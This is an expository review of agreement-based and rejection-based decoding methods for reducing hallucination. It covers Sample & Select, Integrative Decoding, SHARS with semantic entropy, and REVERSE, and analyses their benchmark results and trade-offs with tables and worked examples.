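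The baselines included beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step and outputs the most probable finished one. Another baseline put a SelfCheckGPT score in the same sentence-by-sentence loop. A variant called "independent" sampled whole summaries and picked sentences from them without regenerating. These are the SummaC scores, in the version that needs no extra training ("zero-shot"):

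| Method | CNN/DM, Llama 2 | CNN/DM, Mistral | XSum, Llama 2 | XSum, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.447 | 0.423 | 0.356 | 0.413 |
| Top-p sampling | 0.448 | 0.412 | 0.378 | 0.387 |
| Beam search | 0.474 | 0.447 | 0.386 | 0.420 |
| SelfCheckGPT score in the loop | 0.550 | 0.417 | 0.425 | 0.382 |
| Independent | 0.510 | 0.476 | 0.394 | 0.451 |
| Sample & Select | 0.619 | 0.505 | 0.522 | 0.474 |

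Picking one of the five sentences at random would be plain top-p sampling, apart from the grammar check and the stopping rule, so the top-p row is close to the random-choice control that the Lookback Lens experiments lacked. The rise from 0.448 to 0.619 is good evidence that choosing by overlap score improves the output, at least as SummaC measures it.

The SelfCheckGPT score also measures agreement, but it penalises words that are rare in the pooled samples. A price that occurs once in every sample counts as rarer than "the", which may occur several times in each. Sample & Select gives both words the full score. This may explain part of the gap between 0.550 and 0.619, though Malon and Zhu did not test this. With Mistral, the SelfCheckGPT score did worse than greedy decoding on both datasets, so the benefit of selecting by agreement depends on how agreement is measured.

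The gains were also generally smaller with Mistral. Sample & Select beat beam search by 31% and 35% on the two datasets with Llama 2, but by 13% on each with Mistral.

QAFactEval gives a less favourable picture:

| Method | CNN/DM, Llama 2 | CNN/DM, Mistral | XSum, Llama 2 | XSum, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.595 | 0.552 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Beam search | 0.637 | 0.608 | 0.616 | 0.621 |
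| Sample & Select | 0.642 | 0.557 | 0.600 | 0.559 |

Beam search won three of the four comparisons and lost the other by 0.005. On XSum with Mistral, Sample & Select did worse than greedy decoding.

There is no strong reason to trust SummaC over QAFactEval here. Malon and Zhu compared both with human verdicts on single sentences and found AUROCs of 82% for SummaC and 85% for QAFactEval. QAFactEval missed some errors in which true phrases were combined wrongly, such as a summary that confused the World Cup a footballer had missed in 2006 with the Premier League. SummaC rejected more good sentences, apparently because it is less reliable on sentences that draw on several parts of an article. Samples may agree most when they closely copy a sentence from the article, which would favor SummaC, but Malon and Zhu did not measure copying.

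Beam search is a strong baseline in later work too. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compared decoding methods for four models on two datasets, using another automatic measure, AlignScore. Beam search beat greedy decoding and random sampling in every case. For LLaMA on XSum, beam search scored 86.1, greedy decoding 83.6 and random sampling 67.3, so a method that starts from random samples would have to gain 18.8 points to match beam search in that setting.

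For the human ratings, Malon and Zhu took Llama 2 summaries of 50 randomly chosen articles and the four methods with the highest SummaC scores, which left out greedy decoding. Three crowdworkers rated each sentence. The table gives the percentage of ratings that found no error, and the percentage that found a statement the article contradicts or does not support:

| Method | CNN/DM, no error | CNN/DM, contradicted or unsupported | XSum, no error | XSum, contradicted or unsupported |
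|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 69.0 | 12.6 | 73.9 | 8.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT score in the loop | 71.3 | 7.5 | 63.8 | 11.6 |
| Independent | 68.6 | 16.1 | 73.2 | 11.2 |
| Sample & Select | 74.7 | 8.1 | 74.1 | 8.6 |

On CNN/DM, Sample & Select beat beam search by 5.7 points, mostly because it made fewer contradicted or unsupported statements. On XSum the two were level, with Sample & Select making fewer unsupported statements (6.1% against 7.7%) but more contradictions (2.5% against 0.8%). Its SummaC score on XSum was still much higher than beam search's (0.522 against 0.386), so a large SummaC gain doesn't guarantee a difference that readers would notice.

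Most of the remaining errors were "meaningless" sentences, which made up 13% to 20% of ratings. Raters were told to give this label to the word "Sure!" at the start of a summary, and most of the Llama 2 summaries began with it regardless of decoding method. "Sure!" has no subject or verb, so it should have failed the grammar check, and the paper doesn't explain why it passed.

### Choosing during decoding or afterwards

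The independent variant tests whether it matters that the model continues from the chosen sentence. It uses the same overlap score, but its later sentences come from summaries that may have begun differently from the sentences already chosen. On CNN/DM with Llama 2, it reached a SummaC score of 0.510, against 0.619 for the full method. Human raters reported unsupported statements in 12.1% of their sentence ratings for this variant, compared with 4.6% for the full method. These results are direct evidence for choosing sentences during decoding instead of afterwards.

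One likely reason is that five candidates for the same position in the same text are mostly about the same thing, so a detail that differs between them can indicate an error. The third sentences of five separate summaries may be about different topics, so little overlap between them would not suggest an error.

Malon and Zhu call this conditioning essential, but the results support that claim more strongly for Llama 2 than for Mistral. With Llama 2, regenerating from the chosen sentence accounts for 64% of the SummaC gain over top-p sampling on CNN/DM and 89% on XSum. With Mistral, the shares are 31% and 26%, and most of the improvement remains when the program picks sentences after generation instead.

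### Later agreement-based decoding

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, moved the vote from sentences to single tokens. Their method first samples up to 16 complete answers. It then builds one input per answer, consisting of the prompt, the sampled answer and the prompt again, and the model writes one new answer from all the inputs in parallel. At each step, the program appends the token with the highest total log-probability across the inputs:

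$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y_t} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, [x; r_j; x])$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r_j$ is the $j$-th sampled answer and $y_{<t}$ is the new text so far. Including an answer of £2.4m in the input should make £2.4m more likely whether that answer used "paid" or "bought", so differences in wording matter less than in Sample & Select. The sampled answers stay fixed, but every prediction also depends on the new text. With four samples, the latency per token was about 11 times that of greedy decoding.

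Cheng and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the task of listing five achievements of a computer scientist, accuracy was 1.1 to 15.4 percentage points higher than with greedy decoding. The models with the lowest accuracy under greedy decoding gained least. Llama 2 went from 16.2% to 17.3% and Mistral from 18.6% to 22.6%, while Llama 3 went from 26.6% to 42.0%. This pattern would be expected if a vote helps only when the truth is already common among the samples. The study did not include Sample & Select, so it can't show which kind of vote works better.

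*Monitoring Decoding* (2025) criticises token-by-token voting as sensitive to sampling temperature and often incoherent. In Cheng and colleagues' own tests, accuracy improved at all three temperatures tested, and GPT-4-turbo rated 73% to 83% of answers as equal in coherence to greedy decoding's. But the coherence test used answers of about one sentence, so it is weak evidence about long text.

Other methods returned to choosing among whole answers but compared them using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, instead of word counts. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, found that learned embeddings beat a word-overlap score on average for both short and long answers. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, group the answers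 by embedding and keep the one nearest the centre of the largest group. On CNN/DM, this scored only about one point higher than choosing at random on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

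## SHARS: rejecting sentences until one passes the detector

Selection always adds one of its candidates to the text, even when all of them are wrong. Segment-wise Hallucination Rejection Sampling (SHARS) can discard every draft of a sentence and end the answer if the drafts keep failing the detector. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It is meant for long answers that a model writes from memory, such as biographies. It works with any detector, and the version in the paper measures how uncertain the model is about each fact, so it needs no document or search engine.

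SHARS aims to prevent snowballing, in which early errors lead to later ones. Tu, Meng and colleagues found in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* that later sentences in long answers tended to be less factual and contained more unsupported claims, across a group of now old models that included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Snowballing would produce this pattern, but so would a model that writes what it knows best first and then runs out of facts. Removing an early error helps with snowballing, but if the model has run out of facts, the only remedy without outside information is to stop.

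### From draft to accepted sentence

A secondary summary of the paper by Li and colleagues, on the site Paper Notes, describes the procedure in these steps:

1. The model writes one sentence, continuing from the accepted text.
2. The detector splits the sentence into single facts.
3. The detector tests each fact, and a fact fails if the model's uncertainty about it is above a threshold.
4. If every fact passes, the program keeps the sentence. If only some pass, the model rewrites the sentence using the facts that passed. If none pass, the program discards it.
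5. The program returns to step 1 with the updated text. It stops when the model ends its answer, when the text reaches a length limit, or when a set number of drafts in a row have failed completely.

Suppose a user asks for a biography of Ada Merrow, an invented painter. The first three drafts might go like this:

| Draft | Facts that pass | Facts that fail | What the program adds |
|---|---|---|---|
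| Ada Merrow was born in Leeds in 1931 and trained in Paris. | born in Leeds, born in 1931 | trained in Paris | Ada Merrow was born in Leeds in 1931. |
| She won a national prize in 1962 for her portraits of miners. | none | won a national prize, won it in 1962, won it for portraits of miners | nothing |
| She taught at an art school in Hull. | taught at an art school, the school was in Hull | none | She taught at an art school in Hull. |

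The accepted text is now "Ada Merrow was born in Leeds in 1931. She taught at an art school in Hull." The model continues from this text, so it does not build on the invented prize.

This procedure can rewrite a candidate sentence, whereas ordinary rejection only accepts or refuses it as it stands. A long sentence usually contains several facts, and rejecting it for one error would discard the correct ones too. Li and colleagues reportedly gave the model a list of the facts that had passed and asked it to write a sentence from them. On small and mid-sized models, this worked better than marking the errors in the original sentence and asking the model to delete them.

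A program could instead cut false claims out of the finished answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., 2026) points out that this can leave the text incoherent, because the filtering is separate from the writing. In SHARS, the model writes each new sentence with the repaired text as context, so later sentences can fit what remains. But the rewritten sentence is also model output, and it could add a detail or change the meaning of a fact that had passed.

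### Semantic entropy

The detector is based on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) credits the method to Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. The program asks the model a question several times and sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. If the answers form $M$ groups, and a share $p_i$ of them falls in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

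$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \ln p_i$$

It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. For ten answers, the maximum is ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1.

To test the first draft about Ada Merrow, the program could ask three questions and sample ten answers to each:

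| Question | Answers by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| In what year was Ada Merrow born? | 1931 (10) | 0 |
| In which city was Ada Merrow born? | Leeds (7), Bradford (2), York (1) | 0.80 |
| In which city did Ada Merrow train as a painter? | Paris (3), London (3), Leeds (2), Vienna (1), Rome (1) | 1.50 |

For the birthplace, the calculation is

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

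With a threshold of 1.0, which is an invented value, the birth year and birthplace pass and the training in Paris fails.

Grouping by meaning matters because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. If the ten answers about the birth year were "1931", "in 1931", "She was born in 1931" and seven other phrasings, an entropy computed over exact wording would be 2.30, the highest possible value, even though they all gave the same year. Sample & Select has a milder form of this problem, since an unusual verb lowers a correct sentence's score.

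The program groups two answers together if, according to an entailment model, each implies the other. This rule can split correct answers, because "Leeds" implies "Yorkshire" but not the reverse. If three of the seven correct answers above had given only the county, the groups would have four, three, two and one members. The entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28, and the detector would reject a true claim.

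Chance also affects the result, because ten answers are a small sample. If the model answers Leeds 70% of the time, Bradford 20% and York 10%, another ten answers could easily split five, three and two. The entropy would then be 1.03, and the same fact would fail. Sampling settings also matter. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that too much diversity in the samples inflates the entropy, while too little can hide real inconsistency.

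Some implementations weight answers by their probability instead of counting them. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another benchmark, adds up the weights of the answers in each group, and the Paper Notes summary gives a similar formula for SHARS. Weighting uses more information than counting, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a factor of at most 1, so the wording can influence the score again unless the program corrects for length.

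Semantic entropy measures agreement, so, like Sample & Select, it misses errors that a model repeats. It also doesn't take into account the sentence being tested. If all ten answers named Leeds but the draft had said Bradford, the entropy would still be 0, so a detector must also compare the answers with the draft to catch this error.

### Changes for long text

Semantic entropy works most naturally on a short answer to a single question. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* notes that for a text with several facts, the entropy describes uncertainty about the whole response, and recommends splitting the text into single facts and measuring each separately. Ten biographies of Merrow that agreed on her birth year but disagreed on her training would probably all fall into separate groups, and the entropy would not show which statement was wrong.

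Splitting creates its own problems, so Li and colleagues modified the detector to deal with them and called the result HalluSE. According to the Paper Notes summary, HalluSE first extracts pairs of an entity and a fact about it, which prevents questions that have lost their subject. From "She taught at an art school in Hull", a program that kept only the fact might ask "Where did she teach?". The model could answer about any woman who ever taught, so its answers would vary for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of Merrow. With the entity attached, the question becomes "In which city did Ada Merrow teach?".

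The detector then generates several questions for each fact, using a prompt designed to make the expected answer unambiguous. Correct answers to "Where was Ada Merrow born?" could name a city, a county, a country or a hospital, and so end up in separate groups. Asking "In which city was Ada Merrow born?" avoids most of this problem.

Some questions have several right answers, however carefully the program words them. Suppose Merrow painted miners, harbours and her sister, and the draft says she painted miners. If asked for a subject of her paintings, the model might answer "miners" four times, "harbours" three times and "her sister" three times. All ten answers are correct, but their entropy is 1.09, so the fact would fail. HalluSE therefore instructs the model to give every valid answer each time. Ten complete lists form one group, so their entropy is 0. This works only if the model recalls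 the whole list. A list of two subjects doesn't imply a list of three, so incomplete lists would again split into groups.

Finally, the detector averages the entropy over the questions about a fact and compares the average with the threshold, so the verdict depends less on the wording of any one question. If one question about Merrow's training gave an entropy of 0.80 and another gave 1.50, the fact would fail with an average of 1.15, although it would have passed on the first question alone.

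Averaging, however, misses disagreement between the answers to different wordings. If every answer to one wording were "Paris" and every answer to the other "London", both entropies would be 0, and so would their average. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) instead pools the answers to all versions of a question before grouping them, which in this example would produce two equal groups and an entropy of 0.69. Pooling would be harder to apply to HalluSE if the questions about a fact asked for different things, such as the city and the year.

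On FactualBio, a set of paragraph-length biographies, HalluSE reportedly had a higher AUROC than plain semantic entropy when both used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It also beat an agreement-based check and P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether its own statement is true. HalluSE's ranking was still well short of perfect, so SHARS has to work with a detector that misses some errors and rejects some true facts.

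### Two ways to get a new sentence

When every fact in a draft sentence fails, the program has to generate a different sentence. Li and colleagues compared two strategies for doing this, which the Paper Notes summary calls "Temperature" and "Following".

The Temperature strategy goes back to the accepted text and samples again at a higher temperature, to make the new draft less like the old one. But the accepted text hasn't changed, so if the model tends to mention a prize at this point in Merrow's biography, the next draft may well contain another invented prize. A higher temperature makes a change of topic more likely, but it can also make the text less accurate, as it did for Gunjal and colleagues' image descriptions.

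With Following, the program temporarily keeps the rejected sentence and lets the model write the next one. The model has already covered the prize, so it is likely to move on to something else, such as Merrow's teaching. The program keeps the new sentence if it passes and drops the rejected one. It also leaves the rejected sentence out of the input when the detector samples its answers, because a model that had just read about a national prize would be more likely to confirm it.

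This approach suits open-ended prompts much better than questions with one required answer. A biography needs only some of the many true facts about a person, so the model can leave out a fact it gets wrong. If a user asks where Merrow trained, giving a different fact does not answer the question.

Continuing from the rejected sentence also lets it influence the next one, which is how snowballing happens. After the invented prize, the model might write "The money allowed her to open a studio in Hull." Without the previous sentence, a reader can't tell what money this means, and the studio may also be invented. The detector has to catch the studio claim if it is false, and the fact test doesn't check whether the sentence makes sense on its own.

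The Temperature strategy produces alternative drafts for the same place in the text. Under the Following strategy, each draft depends on the failed one before it, so a program cannot treat successive attempts as independent draws with the same chance of success.

With rewriting, the Following strategy reportedly gave more precise answers, while the Temperature strategy answered more prompts. Without rewriting, these results were reversed.

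### Ending the answer after repeated failures

If a set number of drafts in a row fail completely, SHARS ends the answer. If this happens at the beginning, the system has abstained, and if it happens later, the user gets the sentences accepted so far. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* treats this kind of abstention as a form of selective prediction, in which a predictor may decline to answer when it is too uncertain.

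The rule does not require a separate estimate of whether the model has information about the subject. Suppose the system ends the answer after five drafts in a row fail completely, and drafts fail independently. If the subject is a famous painter, each draft might have a 10% chance of failing completely, so the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.001%. If the painter is obscure and each draft has a 90% chance of failing, that chance would be 59%, and the system would abstain more than half the time.

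The risk of stopping early applies at every sentence, so it grows with the length of the answer. If drafts fail completely 60% of the time, the chance of stopping at any given sentence is 7.8%, but the chance of stopping somewhere in a ten-sentence answer is about 56%. Stopping early is useful if the model is running out of facts, but harmful if a strict threshold is rejecting true sentences.

Lowering the uncertainty threshold makes the detector reject more facts, which tends to raise factual precision and lower the response rate. The response rate reflects only part of the effect, because an answer that stops after two sentences still counts as a response. The number of supported facts per answer measures how much the user received.

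### Results on biographies

The main test used *FactScore* (2023), which splits an answer into single facts and calculates the share that a reliable knowledge source supports. It scores facts separately because long answers mix true and false statements, and a single verdict would lose that information. The *FactScore* paper applied the measure to biographies. An answer with nine supported facts and nine unsupported ones has a factual precision of 50%. If a program cut it to five supported facts and one unsupported fact, precision would rise to 83%, but the reader would lose four true statements.

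Li and colleagues report that SHARS substantially reduces hallucinations in long text while keeping answers at least as informative. The Paper Notes summary supports both claims for Qwen3-32B, with fewer unsupported facts and more supported facts per answer than greedy decoding. Filtering alone could not have added supported facts, so the increase suggests that the model filled the space left by rejected sentences with other true statements.

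Self-Endorse, which also checks statements for agreement across the model's samples, was the best of the other methods. It was more precise than greedy decoding but stated fewer supported facts. Both versions of SHARS, one favouring information and the other precision, were more precise than Self-Endorse and stated more supported facts. The version favouring precision answered fewer prompts than the other.

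Differences in response rate make such comparisons harder to interpret. Suppose a model writes biographies of 80 well-known people with a precision of 70% and of 20 obscure people with a precision of 20%. Its average is 60%. A system that abstained on the 20 obscure people and left the other biographies unchanged would average 70% without correcting any sentences. SHARS answered fewer prompts than greedy decoding, so abstention probably accounts for some of its gain. Abstention is less likely to explain its lead over Self-Endorse, because the version of SHARS that favoured information answered slightly more prompts than Self-Endorse did. Comparing precision on the prompts that every method answered would show whether abstention explains these gains.

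The gains reportedly extended to Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, and to a model already trained with FactAlign, which rewards factual sentences. The gains on the smaller model suggest that the method doesn't depend on a large model's ability to follow complicated instructions.

According to the summary, SHARS was more precise than Self-Endorse even with a simpler entropy that doesn't group answers by meaning, which suggests that the procedure matters more than the choice of uncertainty measure. This is surprising because *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* found that entropy in the original text separated true claims from false ones no better than guessing. Both results can hold if asking separate questions about each fact makes even a simple measure more useful. Part of the gain might also come from steps that have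 little to do with detection, such as moving on to a new topic. A version that rejected facts at random, at the same rate as the detector, would measure that part.

These rankings come from a secondary summary, so they deserve less weight than figures from the paper itself. They also mainly cover biographies, which suit SHARS unusually well because a writer can leave out an uncertain fact and still answer the question.

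### What happens without rewriting

Li and colleagues also ran SHARS without rewriting, discarding any sentence with a failed fact. The response rate reportedly fell steeply under both resampling strategies, while the precision of the remaining answers rose.

A simple calculation shows why the fall can be so large. Suppose each sentence contains four facts, and each fact independently passes the detector half the time. All four facts fail in 6% of drafts, and at least one fails in 94%. With rewriting, the program discards a draft only if all four facts fail, so the chance of five discarded drafts in a row is about one in a million. Without rewriting, it discards a draft if any fact fails, and the chance is 72%. The facts in a real sentence are related (a prize that never existed can't have a correct date), so the real difference would be smaller.

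The result shows that sentences in which every fact passes are much rarer than sentences in which at least one does. In the biography test, the program often ran out of attempts before it found a fully acceptable sentence. This is a serious problem for any system that accepts or rejects whole sentences, and it suggests that much of the benefit of SHARS depends on saving the good parts of mixed sentences.

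A draft also fails when the detector rejects a true fact, so the fall in the pass rate does not measure the clean rate, the probability that a sampled sentence contains no hallucination. If the detector wrongly rejects 20% of true facts, a sentence with four true facts passes only 41% of the time, again assuming independence, so even a model that never made an error would have more than half of these sentences rejected.

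False alarms on this scale are plausible. *False Positives in Entity-Level Hallucination Detection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested five uncertainty-based detectors other than HalluSE on text with labels for each entity. All five often flagged legitimate content as hallucinated. HalluSE's extra questions may reduce the problem, but a strict threshold would still reject some true facts.

Missed errors distort the picture in the other direction, because some hallucinated sentences pass. If $p$ is the clean rate, the share of drafts that pass is

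$$P(\text{pass}) = p \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{clean}) + (1 - p) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{hallucinated})$$

Very different clean rates can produce the same result:

| Clean rate | Clean sentences that pass | Hallucinated sentences that pass | All drafts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 85% | 12% | 19% |

To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check a sample of the rejected sentences against a reliable source. The response rate reflects the clean rate even less directly, because it also depends on how many failures the program allows and how many obscure people are in the test.

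Across the four combinations of strategy and rewriting, precision was higher wherever the response rate was lower. This may be because stricter rejection removed more errors, or because the system abstained more often on people the model had little information about. Both probably contributed, but the averages alone don't show how much each did.

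## REVERSE: going back and resampling phrases in image descriptions

REVERSE builds the detector into the generator, whereas SHARS runs it as a separate step that samples extra answers about every fact in a finished sentence. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, to mark each phrase they write as confident or unconfident. When the probability of an unconfident mark gets too high, the program deletes the phrase and the model tries again, which is a form of rejection with the phrase as the chunk.

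### Training a model to mark its own phrases

Wu and colleagues added three tokens to the model's vocabulary. One opens a key phrase, the confident marker closes a phrase that the image supports, and the unconfident marker closes a phrase that it doesn't. After the last word of a phrase, the model predicts which closing marker comes next, and its probability for the unconfident marker is the detector score. The researchers argue that ordinary token probabilities can't serve as this score because they often don't match how likely the text is to be correct. Token probabilities also don't show where a doubtful phrase begins, so a program couldn't use them to determine how far to go back.

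The researchers built the training data from the 665,000 samples used to train LLaVA-v1.5, an older open vision-language model. These samples contain only correct answers, so the researchers had to create false ones. They used simple rules for yes/no and counting questions. For longer answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini replaced one phrase with another from the same broad category, such as "a green glass bottle" for "a red plastic cup". The final dataset has 1.3 million samples with 6.8 million question-answer pairs, 2.9 million of them hallucinated. Each false answer stops right after the unconfident marker, because the rest of the sentence might not make sense once a phrase has changed.

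Training on false answers could teach the model to write them. To prevent this, the loss leaves out the words of the false phrases:

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log P(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $X$ is the image and the question, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and $m_i$ is 0 for the words of a false phrase and 1 for all other tokens. In an example from Wu and colleagues' conference slides, the question is what feature can be seen on the back of a bus. The correct answer is an advertisement, and the false version has "a window" instead. The model gets a training signal from the unconfident marker after "a window" but not from those words themselves, so it learns to recognise the error without learning to make it.

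The bus example also shows a weakness in the data, because many buses do have a rear window. The prompt gives GPT-4o-mini the question and the answer but not the image, so nothing ensures that a replacement is false. Some phrases marked as unconfident are probably true.

A second concern is that the false phrases come from rules and another model, not from the vision-language model's own errors. Chuang and colleagues avoided the HaluEval dataset for a similar reason. Wu and colleagues report that the probability of the unconfident marker is typically low even when a phrase is hallucinated. A difference between the model's own errors and the synthetic ones could explain this, though Wu and colleagues attribute it to the many words that could fill any gap in a description. They don't report an AUROC for the marker, so readers have to infer its accuracy from the full system's results.

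### Going back and trying again

The program removes the markers before the user sees the text, and uses them during generation as follows:

1. The model writes as usual while the program tracks the probability of the unconfident marker. If it stays below a threshold τ throughout a phrase, the phrase stays.
2. If it reaches τ, the program deletes everything after the last confident marker, and the model writes that part again at a higher temperature.
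3. After K failed attempts in a row, the program assumes that the problem lies further back and returns to the last sentence boundary, which it takes to be the most recent punctuation mark.
4. After N failed attempts in total, it returns the text with a notice that it detected a hallucination but could not correct it.

Wu and colleagues set K to 10 and N to 50. Their main threshold for LLaVA models was 0.003, which is very strict in the sense that a phrase fails even if the model gives the unconfident marker a probability of only 0.5% and the confident marker the other 99.5%.

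In the slides' bus example, the probability is 0.0 at every token until the model writes "a window", when it rises to 0.87. The program goes back to "the back of the bus", and the model continues with "features an advertisement", which passes.

The next example has invented probabilities. The photograph shows a woman on a bench next to a bicycle, and the accepted text is "A woman is sitting on a bench":

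| Attempt | Temperature | New text | Highest probability of the unconfident marker | Result at τ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0 | next to a dog | 0.0200 | rejected |
| 1 | 0.1 | next to a dog | 0.0180 | rejected |
| 2 | 0.2 | beside a dog | 0.0150 | rejected |
| 3 | 0.3 | next to a bicycle | 0.0008 | accepted |

With a threshold of 0.0003, the program would also have rejected the bicycle. The model would then have kept trying until it wrote something very safe or ended the sentence at the bench.

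The first few retries are unlikely to produce anything new because the temperature starts low. Wu and colleagues used a base temperature of 0 in their comparisons and raised it by 0.1 per attempt to a maximum of 0.5 (their pseudocode gives a step of 0.05). In the example from Ji and colleagues with tokens a, b and c, the chance of drawing a token other than a is 0.005% at a temperature of 0.1 and 12% at 0.5. With steps of 0.1, the chance of drawing token a in all ten attempts is about 41%.

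Banning phrases that have already failed would avoid these repeats. The researchers decided against it because a ban works on tokens and often blocks harmless ones such as "a" or "the", which makes the text less fluent.

REVERSE instead adds a hint after the question in the prompt. The hint lists potentially incorrect phrases, such as "a dog", and the model tries again. The researchers included such hints in 20% of the training data so that the model would know how to respond to them. The hint makes the model less likely to repeat a phrase but still allows it to, which is useful when the detector was wrong and the dog is really there.

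In the pseudocode, the count towards N never resets during a description, so one difficult phrase could use up most of the 50 attempts and leave few for later phrases.

### Captioning results

Wu and colleagues tested descriptions of 500 photographs from MS COCO, a large collection with labelled objects, and of 1,004 images from a benchmark called AMBER. The main measure, CHAIR, is the share of objects mentioned in a description that are not in the image. The paper's main text defines CHAIR differently, but the formula in its appendix and the definition in *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) both match this one. Coverage, which the researchers report only for AMBER, is the share of the image's objects that the description mentions.

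These are the results for LLaVA-v1.5 7B, in per cent:

| Method | COCO, CHAIR | COCO, descriptions with a hallucinated object | AMBER, CHAIR | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.4 | 50.0 | 7.8 | 51.0 |
| HA-DPO | 11.0 | 38.2 | 6.7 | 49.8 |
| EOS | 12.3 | 40.2 | 5.1 | 49.1 |
| REVERSE, τ = 0.003 | 10.3 | 37.0 | 6.0 | 52.2 |
| REVERSE, τ = 0.0003 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 26.9 |

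HA-DPO trains a model to prefer correct answers to hallucinated ones, and EOS trains it to avoid overly long descriptions. Neither resamples.

At a threshold of 0.003, REVERSE clearly improved on the unmodified model, reducing hallucinated objects by a third on COCO and slightly raising coverage on AMBER. It did not clearly improve on the other trained models. The 95% confidence interval for its COCO score, 8.9 to 11.7, includes HA-DPO's score of 11.0. On AMBER, EOS had fewer hallucinations than REVERSE but about three points less coverage. The researchers attribute EOS's score to shorter, less informative descriptions.

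The 0.0003 threshold cut the COCO score to 6.1, but coverage on AMBER fell by almost half. The size of this loss is easier to see in numbers of objects. If the images contain 100 labelled objects, the AMBER percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Method | Real objects mentioned | Hallucinated objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 51.0 | 4.3 |
| EOS | 49.1 | 2.6 |
| REVERSE, τ = 0.003 | 52.2 | 3.3 |
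| REVERSE, τ = 0.0003 | 26.9 | 1.1 |

Moving from the looser to the stricter threshold removes 2.2 hallucinated objects and 25.3 real ones, or more than 11 real objects for each hallucinated one. If the stricter version had mentioned fewer objects but kept the looser version's 6.0% error rate, hallucinated objects would still have fallen from 3.3 to 1.7. About three quarters of the reduction therefore comes from mentioning fewer objects, and the rest from a lower error rate among those still mentioned. The counts are approximate because AMBER averages its percentages over images, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

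The COCO results include no coverage figure, so the score of 6.1 looks better on its own than it should. EOS loses about two real objects while removing 1.7 hallucinated ones, a far better trade-off than that of REVERSE at its stricter setting.

The threshold of 0.003 may also make REVERSE look slightly better than it is. Wu and colleagues chose it from a plot of CHAIR against coverage, as the best compromise between the two. They report coverage only on AMBER, so they seem to have tuned the threshold on a benchmark that they also used for the final results. They kept the same threshold for COCO and the question-answering tests, so those results are a fairer check.

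Two other models improved less at their default thresholds. On COCO, CHAIR fell from 14.4 to 12.2 for the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-MORE and from 12.2 to 10.5 for a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. On AMBER, Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR fell only from 7.7 to 7.5, and its coverage from 51.7 to 51.5. Qwen2.5-VL also needed a threshold of 0.01, because the marker's probabilities are not comparable between models. Applying REVERSE to a new model requires training that model and then finding a suitable threshold.

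### Training, resampling and the hint

REVERSE changes the model as well as the decoding, so part of the gain could come from training alone. Wu and colleagues added the parts one at a time for LLaVA-v1.5 7B on AMBER, with τ at 0.003:

| Version | CHAIR | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| With the new training | 7.2 | 53.2 | 36.3 |
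| With resampling as well | 6.0 | 51.0 | 30.5 |
| With the prompt hint as well | 6.0 | 52.2 | 30.4 |

Training accounts for a third of the fall in CHAIR and resampling for the other two thirds. Training also raised coverage, but nearly all of the drop in the share of descriptions with an error came from resampling.

Resampling lowered coverage by 2.2 points, so the model was already leaving out real objects at the looser threshold. The hint restored 1.2 points and had no effect on CHAIR. The researchers conclude that the hint helps the model explore other phrasings. That is plausible, because a model given the failed phrase can replace it with another object instead of dropping the subject. But the evidence is slight, since coverage without the hint was 51.0, just below the full system's 95% interval of 51.1 to 53.5.

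Like Lookback Lens and SHARS, REVERSE has no control run that resamples at random, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on the marker.

### How often the program goes back, and how often that works

On AMBER, REVERSE went back at least once in 63% of the descriptions. The other 37% had a CHAIR score of 5.1, compared with an average of 7.2 over all descriptions. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector can identify good descriptions and leave them unchanged.

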